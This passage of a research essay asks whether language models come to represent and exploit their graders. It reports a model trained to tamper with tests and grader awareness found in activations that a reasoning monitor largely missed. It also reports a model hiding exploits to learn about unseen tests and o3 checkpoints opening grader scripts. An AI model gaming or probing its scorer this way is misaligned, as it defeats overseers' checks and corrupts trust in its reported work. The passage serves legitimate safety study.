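Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b. It was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led it to tamper with the tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

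This is stronger evidence than written reasoning, because the two copies differ only in their beliefs. It also meets Thobani's requirement that a genuine model guide behaviour. But the rise over training comes from a single run of one family of models, without its safety training. The tasks were mostly short, and the models didn't always recall the documents when they needed them. The experiment also concerns what a grader rewards, and a model could respond to that without knowing where the grader runs or how to alter it.

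### Graders in a model's activations

A model may represent its grader without writing about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a network's activations in ordinary language. Anthropic used this method to look for such cases in a version of Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments where another model graded behaviour and was easy to exploit, signs that Mythos 5 was aware of a grader increased during training. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, about 24% of training episodes in these environments showed such awareness, compared with about 3% in deployment.

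Anthropic then suppressed the pattern of activity associated with being graded. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it was following instructions, all habits that Anthropic thinks graders encourage. Its reward in these environments also fell, so the representation helped the model earn reward, but mainly by changing how it presented its work. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced these habits but barely reduced awareness of the grader, so something else contributes to them too.

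Some models have also investigated the mechanism that scores them. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it couldn't see. In their own tests of reward-seeking, versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training searched for the grader or opened its script in up to a third of runs. This resembles the experiment that Cohen and colleagues predict, though an agent may study a scorer just to pass the task, without valuing the reward for its own sake.

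### When a model of the reward process is required

An agent whose exploration reaches its reward mechanism may need to know something about that mechanism. In the robot's building, editing forever is worth 10 and no policy without edits is worth more than 5, so a robot must edit to earn more than half of the best achievable reward. If it plans, its model must assign a high enough value to editing, and if the scanner's settings persist, the model must also track them. A robot that learned to edit by trial and error needs no such model. If editing earns less reward than working, a planner only needs to know that editing isn't worth doing.

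When graders vary, an agent may need to model what they reward even if it never tampers with them. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for loops on half of an agent's coding tasks and for a more compact style on the other half. The instructions don't mention style, but a file in the workspace shows which grader is in use. An agent that ignores the file averages 0.5 however it writes, while one that reads it can score 1. Any agent that averages more than 0.5 must therefore distinguish the two graders, for the same reason that the parcel robot had to remember its overnight reports. It has to know what each grader rewards, but not how the grader works. If the instructions always state the rewarded style, the agent can follow them without a separate model of the grader.

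Broad pretraining doesn't by itself require an agent to model its reward process, since a pretrained model can earn full reward by following its instructions wherever they match the grader. But it makes such a model much more likely. A robot trained from scratch on data without edits has no reason to prefer the record model to the work model, whereas a language model has read about databases and test scripts and can favour the record model before it has edited anything. The o3 results fit this account, but they come from training that combined pretraining with many graders and some access to them. None of the experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so they don't show how much each contributes.
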